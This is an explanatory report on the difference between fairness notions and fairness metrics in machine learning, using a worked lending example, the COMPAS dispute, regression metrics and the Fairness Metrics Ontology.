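# Fairness notions and fairness metrics in machine learning: the distinction and the ontology of algorithmic fairness

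## What are fairness notions and fairness metrics?

Researchers on fairness in machine learning study whether models that make or inform decisions about people treat some groups worse than others, and how to detect this. For example, a bank's lending model might approve 60% of the applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B. A fairness notion is a condition that a model either satisfies or fails, such as equal approval rates, which this model fails. A fairness metric measures how far a model is from satisfying a notion. Here, the metric is the difference in approval rates, and its value is 10 percentage points.

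A second model that approved 60% and 58% would fail the same notion, but with a gap of only 2 points. The bank could also divide the rates instead of subtracting them, which gives a ratio of about 0.83 (50/60) for the original model and about 0.97 (58/60) for the second. The notion therefore has at least two metrics. When a model satisfies the notion, each metric takes its perfect value, which is 0 for the difference and 1 for the ratio.

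### Counting predictions and outcomes

Most other notions need three facts about each applicant. The first is the group, G, usually a protected group, whose members share a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race or sex. The second is the true outcome, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The third is the model's prediction of that outcome, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). The bank approves exactly those applicants for whom Ŷ is 1. A real bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, but we assume it does for the invented counts below, as *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) does in its own loan example.

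| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 48 | 40 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 12 | 10 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 12 | 10 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 28 | 40 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The four counts for a group make up its confusion matrix, a table comparing the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. "Positive" means the outcome coded as 1, whether or not it is desirable. If a model predicts whether someone on parole will commit a new crime, committing one is the positive outcome.

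Dividing one count by another gives group statistics, which are rates for one group alone.

| Group statistic | Share it gives | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | of all applicants, those approved | 60/100 = 0.60 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | of those who would repay, those approved | 48/60 = 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | of those who would default, those approved | 12/40 = 0.30 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
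| Positive predictive value | of those approved, those who would repay | 48/60 = 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 |

The groups also differ in their base rate, the share of people whose true outcome is positive. In group A, 60 of 100 people would repay, compared with 50 of 100 in group B. A fairness notion requires the two groups' rates to be equal, and a fairness metric is the difference or ratio between them. None of these rates is a notion or a metric by itself, because one group's rate, such as the true positive rate of 0.80 in group A, has no bearing on fairness between groups until it is compared with the other group's.

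### The standard notions

Statistical parity is the formal name for equal approval rates. All groups must receive the positive prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) stands for the probability of approval among members of group A. The lending model fails the condition because the two groups' probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50. Statistical parity will appeal to people who think both groups have an equal claim to credit, but it ignores who would repay. Garg and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. In the table, a perfect model would approve the 60 people in group A and the 50 in group B who would repay, leaving the same gap of 10 percentage points. Statistical parity would also allow the bank to choose carefully in one group and at random in the other. Few people would want it in medicine.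 Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, observe that clinicians have no reason to predict an illness equally often in men and women if it is more common in one sex.

Equalized odds brings the true outcome in. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

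P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The idea behind equalized odds is that no group should bear more than its share of the model's mistakes. In the example, people who would repay have a 0.80 chance of getting a loan in both groups. But people who would default have a 0.30 chance in group A and a 0.20 chance in group B, so the model fails equalized odds. It satisfies a weaker notion, equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

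Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the people the model approved and requires that a positive prediction be correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The model satisfies this notion because 0.80 of approved applicants in each group would repay, so a loan officer can interpret an approval the same way for both groups. With these eight counts, the model satisfies one notion and fails two. In the loan example that Garg and colleagues use, with 60 applicants in an orange group and 40 in a blue one, the model fails all three. Its selection rates are 0.6 and 0.3, its true positive rates are 0.7 and 0.4, and its positive predictive values are about 0.78 and 0.67.

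### Independence, separation and sufficiency

These notions belong to three families, which differ in what they hold fixed while comparing groups. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the upright bar means "among people who have the same":

- Independence: Ŷ ⊥ G
- Separation: Ŷ ⊥ G | Y
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ G | Ŷ

Under independence, knowing someone's group doesn't help in guessing the model's prediction. Under separation, it doesn't help once the true outcome is known. Under sufficiency, knowing the group doesn't help in guessing the true outcome once the prediction is known. Grazioso and colleagues derive their metrics from these three families, and the paper on *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistical programming language R, uses the same division.

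When both the prediction and the outcome are yes-or-no, independence is the same as statistical parity, and separation is the same as equalized odds. Predictive parity is only one part of sufficiency, which also requires refusals to be correct equally often in each group. The lending model satisfies predictive parity but fails sufficiency, because 28 of the 40 people it refused in group A would have defaulted (0.70), compared with 40 of the 50 in group B (0.80). Some authors reserve the name "predictive parity" for the stricter condition that includes both parts, so two authors can agree on all the figures for this model and still disagree about whether it satisfies predictive parity.

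The general formulas also cover cases that the table cannot. Many models produce a score, which someone later converts to a decision by applying a threshold. If the score replaces Ŷ, sufficiency requires that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group turn out positive. Garg and colleagues call this calibration, though other authors use that word for a stronger requirement, for example that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Conditional versions compare only people who are alike in some respect that the decision-maker considers a legitimate reason to treat people differently, such as credit history. Choosing that respect is a moral judgement, and a poor choice can hide a disparity, because credit history, for example, may be a proxy for race.

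Whether one model can satisfy notions from different families at once is a question with mostly negative answers when base rates differ.

### Individual fairness, and another kind of "metric"

All the notions so far compare groups, and for a yes-or-no decision anyone who has the eight counts can check them. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues put forward in 2012, needs more than counts. It requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In its usual form, for any two people x and y,

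D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) is the model's treatment of x (in general a probability for each possible decision), D is the distance between two such treatments, and d is the distance between the two people. If two applicants are nearly alike, their chances of a loan must be nearly alike too. The literature calls d a "similarity metric" or "distance metric", and this is the mathematician's sense of the word, a measure of how far apart two things are. It is not a fairness metric. A fairness metric is something one computes about a model after stating a notion, whereas d is part of the notion itself, and until someone supplies it there is nothing for the model to satisfy or fail. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that it has to come from outside the method. As Grazioso and colleagues remark, that takes an agreement about which differences between people matter, and such agreement is rare.

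### How the definitions multiplied

Several of these conditions are older than machine learning. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington compared four of them for educational tests. They became a public matter through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the tool in May 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly at about the same rate for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%), but made different kinds of errors for the two groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and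 48% of white defendants as low risk.

The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica was comparing false positive and false negative rates, which equalized odds requires to be equal across groups, while Northpointe was defending something close to predictive parity. Both could be right about the numbers because they were using different measures and the groups reoffended at different rates. They disagreed about which condition the tool should meet, so rechecking the numbers could not settle the dispute.

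According to Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, the debate about whether fairness criteria are compatible and the more urgent search for their philosophical grounds both date from this case. Researchers then proposed many criteria, and in 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a conference tutorial titled "21 fairness definitions and their politics".

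The vocabulary grew untidily too. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". One condition can have several names. Equalized odds is also called "error rate balance", "disparate mistreatment" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality", and statistical parity is also called "demographic parity". "Group fairness" can mean statistical parity alone or every notion that compares groups. In *An Ontology for Fairness Metrics* (2022), Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues gave this confusion of names as one of their reasons for building a catalogue of the field.

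The other problem is that authors use the same words for the condition and the number. Hertweck and colleagues note that "criterion" and "metric" are often used interchangeably in the literature. Garg and colleagues call equalized odds both a "metric" and a "measure", though they define it as a condition. The *Fairmetrics* paper begins a summary of "fairness metrics" within a few lines of the section heading "Fairness Criteria". *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape* (2021) uses "metrics" in its title and "definitions" and "notions" in its abstract.

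A similar distinction predates the dispute. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a 2015 survey in which Indrė Žliobaitė separated statistical tests, which indicate only whether discrimination is present, from measures, which quantify its extent. Makhlouf and colleagues then match both to what they call group fairness "notions", and no longer distinguish between the two.

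People confuse fairness notions with fairness metrics partly because "the rates are equal" and "the gap is zero" are the same claim when a model satisfies a notion exactly. The distinction matters when it doesn't. Suppose an auditor reports that a lending model has "a statistical parity of 0.1". The bank can't tell from the notion's name alone whether 0.1 is a difference, meaning one group's approval rate is 10 percentage points below the other's, or a ratio, meaning members of one group get loans a tenth as often as members of the other.

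### Two senses of "ontology"

In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable specification of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. A medical ontology might record that pneumonia is a disease of the lung, so that a program can conclude that a patient with pneumonia has a lung disease. The catalogue by Franklin and colleagues is such an ontology. The current file, which McGuinness, Powers and colleagues (2022) published as *Fairness Metrics Ontology*, has separate entries for "fairness notion" and "fairness metric". Users can combine it with a reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, to infer from a model's evaluation results which notions the model satisfies.

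In philosophy, ontology is the study of what kinds of things there are. An ontology of algorithmic fairness therefore covers what kind of thing fairness is and what can have it. A model may be fair in itself, as it can be accurate. Or perhaps only a decision, or the bank that makes it, can be fair, and a model is called fair only in a loose sense. A programmer can enter "statistical parity" in a file as a fairness notion without taking a view on which of these is right.

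## How exactly is the line between a notion and a metric drawn?

Hertweck and colleagues (2024) draw the line most clearly, in a short passage on terminology. They call a fairness notion a "criterion", meaning a binary condition that a decision-making system either fulfils or does not. They expect every real system to fall short, so they also want a number for the shortfall, and they call that number a metric. If the criterion requires some quantity M to be the same for everyone in a set, one possible metric is the largest value of M minus the smallest. Requiring that difference to stay below a limit t produces what they call an approximate criterion, which is again binary.

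They warn that one criterion can be turned into several metrics, and that one metric can fit several criteria. For a criterion of equality, they list the Gini coefficient (an index economists use for income inequality), the variance, the difference between the largest and smallest values, and the ratio of those two values. With five groups, the difference depends only on the two groups at the extremes, while the variance depends on all five. Conversely, an auditor who knows only that a lender tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores can't tell whether the lender wants the averages to match or the whole distribution of scores.

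The same distinction appeared in other words six years earlier. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) complained that existing work could settle whether an algorithm was unfair but offered no principled way to measure how unfair it was. They compare two classifiers that each judge the same ten people. Both violate the condition that people who deserve similar outcomes should receive similar outcomes. The first wrongly refuses two people and wrongly accepts two, while the second wrongly refuses three and wrongly accepts three. They score each person 0 if wrongly refused, 1 if correctly judged and 2 if wrongly accepted, then apply an inequality index from economics to the scores. The result is 0.2 for the first classifier and 0.3 for the second. They wanted such numbers because designers often cannot satisfy several fairness conditions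 at once and have to pick the least unfair algorithm from a set of unfair ones, and a condition that every candidate fails does not help them choose.

Put formally, notions and metrics take the same inputs and differ in what they return:

- Notion: (model, population, groups) → yes or no
- Metric: (model, population, groups) → a number

Whether statistical parity holds depends on the model, the people and the groups. A lending model could satisfy it among last year's applicants and fail it among this year's, or satisfy it between men and women and fail it between ethnic groups. A claim that a model satisfies statistical parity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the people and the groups. For individual fairness, the distance between people, d, replaces the groups.

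Notions and metrics differ in more than their type of output, because a useful metric also has to distinguish small failures from large ones. Anyone can turn a yes-or-no answer into a number by writing 0 when the model satisfies the notion and 1 when it doesn't. But that number is 1 whether the gap is 2 percentage points or 40, so it adds nothing to the notion.

### Four layers

Four layers lie between the raw counts and a usable test. The table shows statistical parity at each layer for the two lending models from the previous section.

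| Layer | For statistical parity | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group statistic | Selection rate of each group | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.58 |
| Notion | The two rates are equal | No | No |
| Metric | Difference between the rates | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Thresholded notion | The difference is at most 0.05 | No | Yes |

The invented limit of 0.05 turns the metric back into a yes-or-no condition. This condition is weaker than the original because every model with equal selection rates meets it, and so do many models without them. It also depends on which metric the bank limits. If the bank had instead required a ratio of at least 0.80, the first model would also have passed, with 0.83. One notion can therefore produce two thresholded notions, and a model can meet one but not the other.

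A thresholded notion is still a notion, so it can have its own metric. The bank could record how far the gap exceeds the limit, which is 0.05 for the first model and 0 for the second.

However, a definition can include a limit without being a thresholded notion. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) studies bounded group loss, a notion that requires the prediction error in each group to stay below a level fixed in advance. The limit applies to each group's error separately, with no comparison between groups. If the level is 10, a model with an average error of 2 in group A and 9 in group B satisfies the notion despite the large difference. Bounded group loss isn't a relaxed form of equal error, because it isn't meant to make the groups' errors equal.

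Restating a notion can also change the metric without changing the notion. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, replace approval rates with the average benefit each group gets from the decisions. If an approval is worth the same to everyone, whether or not they would repay, then equal average benefit and equal approval rates are the same condition. Their metric is the absolute difference in average benefit, which they prove equals the difference in approval rates multiplied by the value of an approval. If a loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, the first model's gap of 0.10 becomes $100 per applicant. The same models pass under both formulations, but the shortfall is in different units.

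### Exact metrics

A metric takes its perfect value when the model satisfies the notion. A metric is exact if its perfect value also guarantees that the model satisfies the notion. For yes-or-no decisions, the difference in selection rates is an exact metric of statistical parity, because a group's selection rate determines its whole distribution of results. If two groups have the same rate, their distributions are the same.

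This changes in regression, where a model predicts a quantity, such as a credit score from 0 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues define statistical parity for regression as statistical independence between the prediction and the protected attribute. The two groups must then have the same distribution of predictions, which means that for every value z,

P(Ŷ ≤ z | G = A) = P(Ŷ ≤ z | G = B)

Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a score of 50, and gives half of group B a 0 and the other half a 100. Both groups average 50, so the difference in means is 0, its perfect value. But the two groups have no scores in common, so anyone who sees a person's score can tell which group that person belongs to. The difference in means is therefore not an exact metric of statistical parity, because it can be 0 even when a model fails statistical parity about as badly as a model can.

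The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does detect it. This distance is the largest gap, across all possible cut-offs z, between the shares of the two groups with scores at or below z.

| Cut-off z | Share of group A at or below z | Share of group B at or below z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From 50 to just under 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance here is 0.5. A bank that approved everyone with a score above 40 would accept all of group A and half of group B, while a bank with a cut-off of 60 would accept none of group A and half of group B. The distance is the largest gap in approval rates that any single cut-off could produce. It is 0 only if no cut-off produces a gap, which means the distributions are identical, so the metric is exact.

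Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, defines a notion by setting a threshold on this distance. A model satisfies "ε-statistical parity" if the distance is at most ε, so setting ε to 0 gives statistical parity. The model in the example satisfies the condition when ε is 0.5 but not when it is smaller. A limit of 0 on the difference in means would not guarantee statistical parity, because this model would meet it.

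A notion can have more than one exact metric. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the average gap over all cut-offs instead of the largest one. In the example, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.5 at every cut-off, so the average is also 0.5. The version in the ontology by McGuinness and colleagues compares each group's predictions with everyone's instead of with the other group's. If the two groups are the same size, it gives 0.25 for this model. A value of 0 means the same thing in all three metrics, but their other values can differ.

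Han and colleagues make exactness a formal requirement for any metric of statistical parity, which they call demographic parity. They call this requirement "Sufficiency", which is unrelated to the family of notions of the same name. They also show that the failure occurs with real data. In one experiment on Adult, a standard set of US census records, training a neural network with a fairness penalty cut the difference between men's and women's average predictions from about 26 percentage points to 1.3. But the area between the two groups' full distribution curves, measured on a scale from 0 to 200%, fell only from about 99% to 81%, so the distributions remained far apart.

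A metric can be exact for one notion and inexact for another. The difference in means is an exact metric for the notion that requires equal means, which McGuinness and colleagues list in their ontology as a separate notion for regression. Something similar happens when a bank converts scores to decisions. Han and colleagues imagine four people, two in each group, with scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. At a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves one person in each group, and the gap in selection rates is 0. At 0.6, it approves only the person with 0.65, and the gap is 0.5 (the paper prints 0.67, apparently by mistake). The gap of 0 at the first cut-off correctly shows that the *decisions* satisfy statistical parity, but it isn't evidence that the *scores* do.

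A smaller difficulty is that a ratio can be undefined even when the notion is satisfied. A model that approves nobody satisfies statistical parity, since both selection rates are 0. The difference between the rates is 0, as it should be, but the ratio is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An auditor who relies on the ratio needs a separate rule for this case.

### Maximin

The four layers require that one can state the notion before measuring the distance from it. Maximin, which John Rawls made famous in political philosophy, does not easily fit this requirement. Under maximin, a decision-maker should choose the option that leaves the worst-off as well off as possible, and may accept inequality if the worst-off gain from it.

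Suppose a bank's lending rule gives the worse-off group an average benefit of 4 on some scale. That is better than 3. But the 4 alone doesn't show whether the rule satisfies maximin, because the answer depends on whether the bank could have adopted another rule that would give the worse-off group 5. Baumann and colleagues therefore write the condition relative to a set R of possible rules. A rule r′ satisfies maximin if

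worst(r′) ≥ worst(r) for every rule r in R

where worst(r) is the expected benefit of the worst-off group under rule r. If the bank's analysts discover a better rule tomorrow, today's rule will stop satisfying maximin, although nothing about its treatment of any applicant has changed. Statistical parity never behaves like this. Selection rates of 0.60 and 0.50 settle the matter whatever else the bank might have done.

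Hertweck and colleagues use this difference to sort theories of justice into two types. In "criterion-type" theories, such as equality or the demand that everyone reach a minimum, one can check whether the goal is met by looking at the actual distribution alone. "Optimization-type" theories, such as maximin, require comparing that distribution with the alternatives. For maximin, they offer a metric but no criterion. The metric is the expected benefit of the worst-off 5% of individuals, because the single worst-off person may be an outlier. They add in a footnote that one could create a criterion by requiring the best value among all possible distributions.

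Unless someone supplies the set of alternative rules, R, maximin gives a number but no notion. Strictly, that number isn't yet a fairness metric in the sense used so far, because higher is better but there is no perfect value against which to measure a model's shortfall. Once R is known, the metric can be the gap between the best attainable value and the actual one, with a perfect value of 0. If the best feasible rule would give the worse-off group 5, a rule that gives it 4 has a shortfall of 1. In the formal scheme, R becomes a fourth input for both the notion and the metric. In practice, few banks could list every rule in R, because the rules open to a bank depend on its data, its budget and the skill of its analysts.

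### Equalized odds

Equalized odds, by contrast, is a clear notion, but it consists of two equalities, so there are two gaps to measure. In the lending example, the gap is 0 for true positive rates and 0.10 for false positive rates.

Neither gap alone is an exact metric of equalized odds. The gap in true positive rates is 0 here even though the model fails equalized odds. That gap is an exact metric of a weaker notion, equality of opportunity. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), a survey and experimental comparison of fair classification methods, keeps two separate metrics and describes equalized odds as the notion they jointly measure. One of them uses true negative rates instead of false positive rates, but the size of the gap is the same because the two rates add up to 1 in each group.

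Getting a single number requires combining the two gaps. For the lending model, the larger gap is 0.10 and the average is 0.05. Both combinations are exact if they use the gaps' absolute values. Suppose group A's true positive rate is 0.10 higher than group B's and its false positive rate is 0.10 lower. The model is then more accurate for group A in both respects, but the signed gaps average to 0, so an auditor using that average would pass a model that fails both halves of the notion.

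Keeping the two gaps separate avoids this, but models can't always be ranked by a pair of numbers. If one model has gaps of 0 and 0.10 and another has gaps of 0.06 and 0.06, the definition of equalized odds doesn't determine which is closer to satisfying it.

### How other authors use the words

Islam and colleagues use the terms much as this report does. They tabulate 34 fairness notions, each with a corresponding metric, and give formulas, ranges and perfect values for the five metrics in their experiments. Their table supports the point that a notion can have more than one metric and a metric more than one notion. Demographic parity has two metrics, and the "counterfactual effect" metric is used for two notions. But in 12 of the 34 rows, the notion and the metric have the same name, as with calibration. They also say that people often call the ratio of selection rates "demographic parity",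 which is the name of its notion.

Speicher and colleagues also distinguish a "notion" from a "condition". For them, a notion is a looser idea, such as equal opportunity, and a condition is its formal statement, such as equal false positive rates for all groups. One notion may therefore cover several conditions.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) uses the terms differently. Its "fairness metrics" are the quantities compared across groups, which makes them group statistics. The comparison yields a "fairness score" for the degree of unfairness, and requiring the score to take a specific value yields a "fairness criterion". This reverses the order of construction, because the number now comes before the condition. Every score is then exact for its own criterion by definition, because the criterion only requires the score to take that value. The problem with the difference in means remains, but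 it becomes a question of whether "the means are equal" was the condition anyone wanted.

Other authors call the condition itself a metric. Garg and colleagues ask when a predictor can satisfy several "metrics" at once. Google's machine learning glossary defines a fairness metric as a mathematical definition of fairness "that is measurable", and it describes demographic parity as a fairness metric that a model's results can satisfy. Its entries for equalized odds and predictive parity explain how to check whether a model passes. None of these entries gives a number for how far a failing model falls short. Grazioso and colleagues still used the word this way in November 2026, when they wrote that the most prominent metrics "cannot in general be jointly satisfied".

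Even authors who draw the distinction don't always keep to it. Baumann and colleagues use "metric" for group statistics such as the true positive rate, for the difference in average benefit, and for statistical parity itself. A companion paper, *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022), uses "score" for the degree to which a system fulfils a fairness criterion, but it also calls statistical parity and equalized odds "metrics".

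| Source | Group statistic | Notion | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertweck and colleagues (2024) | measure | criterion | metric |
| Islam and colleagues | rate | notion | metric |
| Speicher and colleagues | rate | condition | measure |
| *Fairness vs Performance* | metric | criterion | score |
| Baumann and colleagues | metric | criterion or metric | metric |
| Garg and colleagues | rate | metric or measure | no fixed term |

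### Does the looser usage do harm?

The distinction between a notion and a metric often doesn't matter. Garg and colleagues study which fairness conditions can be satisfied together, and all their proofs would still hold if "notion" replaced "metric" throughout the paper. Readers can easily understand "the model satisfies the metric" as shorthand for "the metric takes its perfect value".

Notions of fairness are incompatible when a model cannot satisfy them all at once, but their metrics can still be measured and reported together. An auditor can report both that a lending model's selection rates differ by 0.10 and that its positive predictive values differ by 0. When base rates differ, no model can have perfect values on the metrics for statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all at once. Google's glossary calls this the "incompatibility of fairness metrics", and a reader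 who took that phrase literally might measure only one of them and lose information for no reason. The entry also infers from the incompatibility of some notions that there is no single universal metric for quantifying fairness. That conclusion may be right, but it needs the further premise that people disagree about which notion matters in which setting.

Criticism of a metric can also be mistaken for criticism of the notion it measures. Han and colleagues object to the difference in means, but add that they are not rejecting demographic parity as a definition of fairness. Their position is that the condition is sound but the usual metric for it is not, which no one could state while treating demographic parity as the metric itself.

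I think the most serious problem with blurring the distinction would be that it hides a choice. A designer who settles on "statistical parity" still has to choose between a difference and a ratio, or between the largest gap and the average one, but calling it a metric makes it seem that nothing is left to decide. Speicher and colleagues found that designers of fair learning methods made such choices ad hoc, for example by ignoring the relative sizes of the groups without explaining why. Google's glossary mentions training a model with a penalty "for violating a fairness metric". This requires a number for the size of the violation, which someone has to pick because the glossary's definitions don't supply one. Hertweck and colleagues end by asking for research into the moral differences between metrics of a single criterion, a request that makes sense only if criteria and metrics are separate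 things.

None of these authors documents a case in which the vocabulary by itself misled a bank or a court, and printing the formula prevents misunderstanding better than choosing the right term. If an author prints |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10, the meaning is clear even if the author calls statistical parity a metric. Without a formula, readers may still have to guess how to interpret the number, even if every term is correct.

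## How does the Fairness Metrics Ontology encode the distinction?

The term "statistical parity" is used for both a condition and a number. Readers can usually tell which is meant, but a program that draws conclusions from stored definitions cannot, so whoever writes those definitions has to decide what each term refers to. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute attempted this for the whole field with the Fairness Metrics Ontology (FMO), presented in *An Ontology for Fairness Metrics*. They wanted to help non-experts choose a metric and interpret the result.

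The 2022 version covered classification. *An Ontology for Reasoning About Fairness in Regression and Machine Learning* (Franklin, Powers and colleagues, 2023) extended it to regression, for which the group had found no earlier review of fairness metrics. The group then added concepts for clustering, which groups similar people or objects. The current file, last revised in April 2024, combines all three parts. *Towards an Ontology-Driven Approach to Document Bias* (Russo and Vidal, 2025) reports 1,239 classes in FMO, a total that probably includes classes from the ontologies it builds on.

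### Classes, properties and reasoners

A class is a kind of thing, such as "ML model", and its members are particular things, such as one bank's lending model. A property is a relation between things. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard format for data on the web, stores each fact as a statement with a subject, a property and a value, such as (lending model, has evaluation, evaluation 1). Linked statements form a knowledge graph.

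The Web Ontology Language (OWL) adds logical rules about classes. The most important one here is the subclass rule. If "lending model" is a subclass of "ML model", every lending model is also an ML model. A reasoner applies such rules to the stored facts to derive new facts. People retrieve the results with SPARQL, a query language for RDF data.

### The two definitions

McGuinness and colleagues define a fairness notion as a formally stated condition that one can observe "as a property of a predictive model" by looking at how the model treats different cohorts, which are sets of people in the data who share an attribute, such as sex. They give "criterion", the word Hertweck and colleagues use, as a synonym. They define a fairness metric as "a measurement of some fairness notion in a machine-learning model or dataset".

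Under these definitions, every fairness metric needs a notion to measure. A true positive rate is not a fairness metric, and the file has a separate class for it, "evaluation metric". There is a class for each of the four layers from the previous section:

| Layer | Class in FMO | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group statistic | Evaluation metric | True positive rate in group A |
| Notion | Fairness notion | Equal true positive rates |
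| Metric | Fairness metric | Difference between the true positive rates |
| Thresholded notion | Thresholded fairness notion | That difference is at most 0.05 |

The two definitions are not quite consistent, because a notion is a property of a predictive model but a metric can measure a notion in a dataset. For example, a bank could compare the repayment rates of two groups in its old records before it had built any model. The comparison would count as a fairness metric, but there would be no model to have the property it measures. *Taming the Sea of Errors*, by Ferrario, Porello and colleagues, instead treats an inference made in a particular situation as the thing that may be biased. The definition of a notion leaves open the philosophical question of whether a model is the right kind of thing to be fair.

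### How the file connects notions and metrics

McGuinness and colleagues define two general classes of metric. A difference-based metric measures "any fairness notion" using differences between cohorts, and a ratio-based metric does so using ratios. The notion determines which quantity to compare. A property called "prioritizes" links each notion to the evaluation metrics on which it mainly depends. Equality of opportunity, for example, depends on the true positive rate, so its difference-based metric is the difference in true positive rates between cohorts, and its ratio-based metric is their ratio. The ontology can therefore represent several metrics of one notion without defining each separately.

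The class "statistical fairness test" fits less well. Its definition also begins with "a measurement of any fairness notion", but the measurement is a test of how likely it is that the cohorts exhibit the notion, for example by comparing p-values. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Approval rates of 60% and 50% give a p-value of about 0.16 with 100 people in each group and far below 0.001 with 1,000 in each, although the model is equally far from statistical parity in both cases. Žliobaitė's 2015 survey separated tests from measures, whereas FMO describes both as measurements of a notion.

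The file has two classes for notions that are weaker versions of others. One is the relaxed notion, such as equality of opportunity, which keeps one of the two equalities in equalized odds and drops the other. The other is the thresholded notion, which, according to its entry, is satisfied if another notion "is within a certain threshold". Read literally, this makes no sense, because a notion is a condition and only a number can be within a threshold. The definition leaves out the metric, which matters because a model can fail a limit on the difference and pass one on the ratio, as the lending model did.

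The ontology includes independence, separation and sufficiency as "high-level notions", along with a fourth, for regression only, that requires the model's error to be independent of the protected attribute. Each high-level notion has two classes, a strict one such as "independence" and a broader one such as "independence-class fairness notion", which also holds relaxed and strengthened variants. McGuinness and colleagues say they did this for ease of understanding, but it also prevents a logical error. Strict independence is a subclass of "approval rates within 5 points", because every model with equal rates also has rates within 5 points of each other. People naturally file a variant under the original, but if a programmer made this variant a subclass of strict independence, a reasoner would infer that a model with a 2-point gap had equal rates.

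The file also groups notions by worldview, the assumption about the data behind each one. Under "What You See is What You Get", the data are trustworthy. Under "We're All Equal", differences between groups in the data come from structural inequality or other biases. In the lending example, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. Someone with the first worldview would accept a model that reflects this gap, while someone with the second would not. The file attaches worldviews to notions rather than metrics, which seems right because beliefs about the data don't change the 0.10 difference in approval rates, but they do affect whether equal approval rates are reasonable to require.

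FMO lists synonyms under one entry and gives different conditions separate entries, which settles some of the confusion over names. It uses "predictive parity" only for equal positive predictive values, with "outcome test" as a synonym. Some authors use "predictive parity" for a stricter condition, which FMO calls "conditional use accuracy equality" and lists with the synonym "overall predictive parity". FMO also separates two meanings of calibration, calling the weaker condition "test-fairness" and the stronger one "well calibration".

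### From evaluation results to notions

For the lending model, a reasoner infers notions from evaluation results, starting from the eight counts. An analyst records the counts in a knowledge graph as an evaluation of the model on two cohorts, and a program calculates the group statistics. The program also has to subtract one group's rate from the other's and store the result, because standard OWL has no arithmetic.

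| Notion in FMO | Statistic compared | Group A | Group B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Treatment equality | False negatives per false positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Statistical parity | Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
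| Overall accuracy equality | Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.04 |

The reasoner then needs a rule for each notion, such as "a model whose difference in true positive rates is 0 satisfies equal opportunity". Applying these rules to the table shows that the model satisfies the notions in the first three rows. Treatment equality did not come up when this report introduced the lending model, so a systematic search can find notions that an analyst was not looking for. This notion may be of little interest, because it requires only that the ratio between the two kinds of error be the same in each group. A model could satisfy it while making ten times as many errors in one group as in the other.

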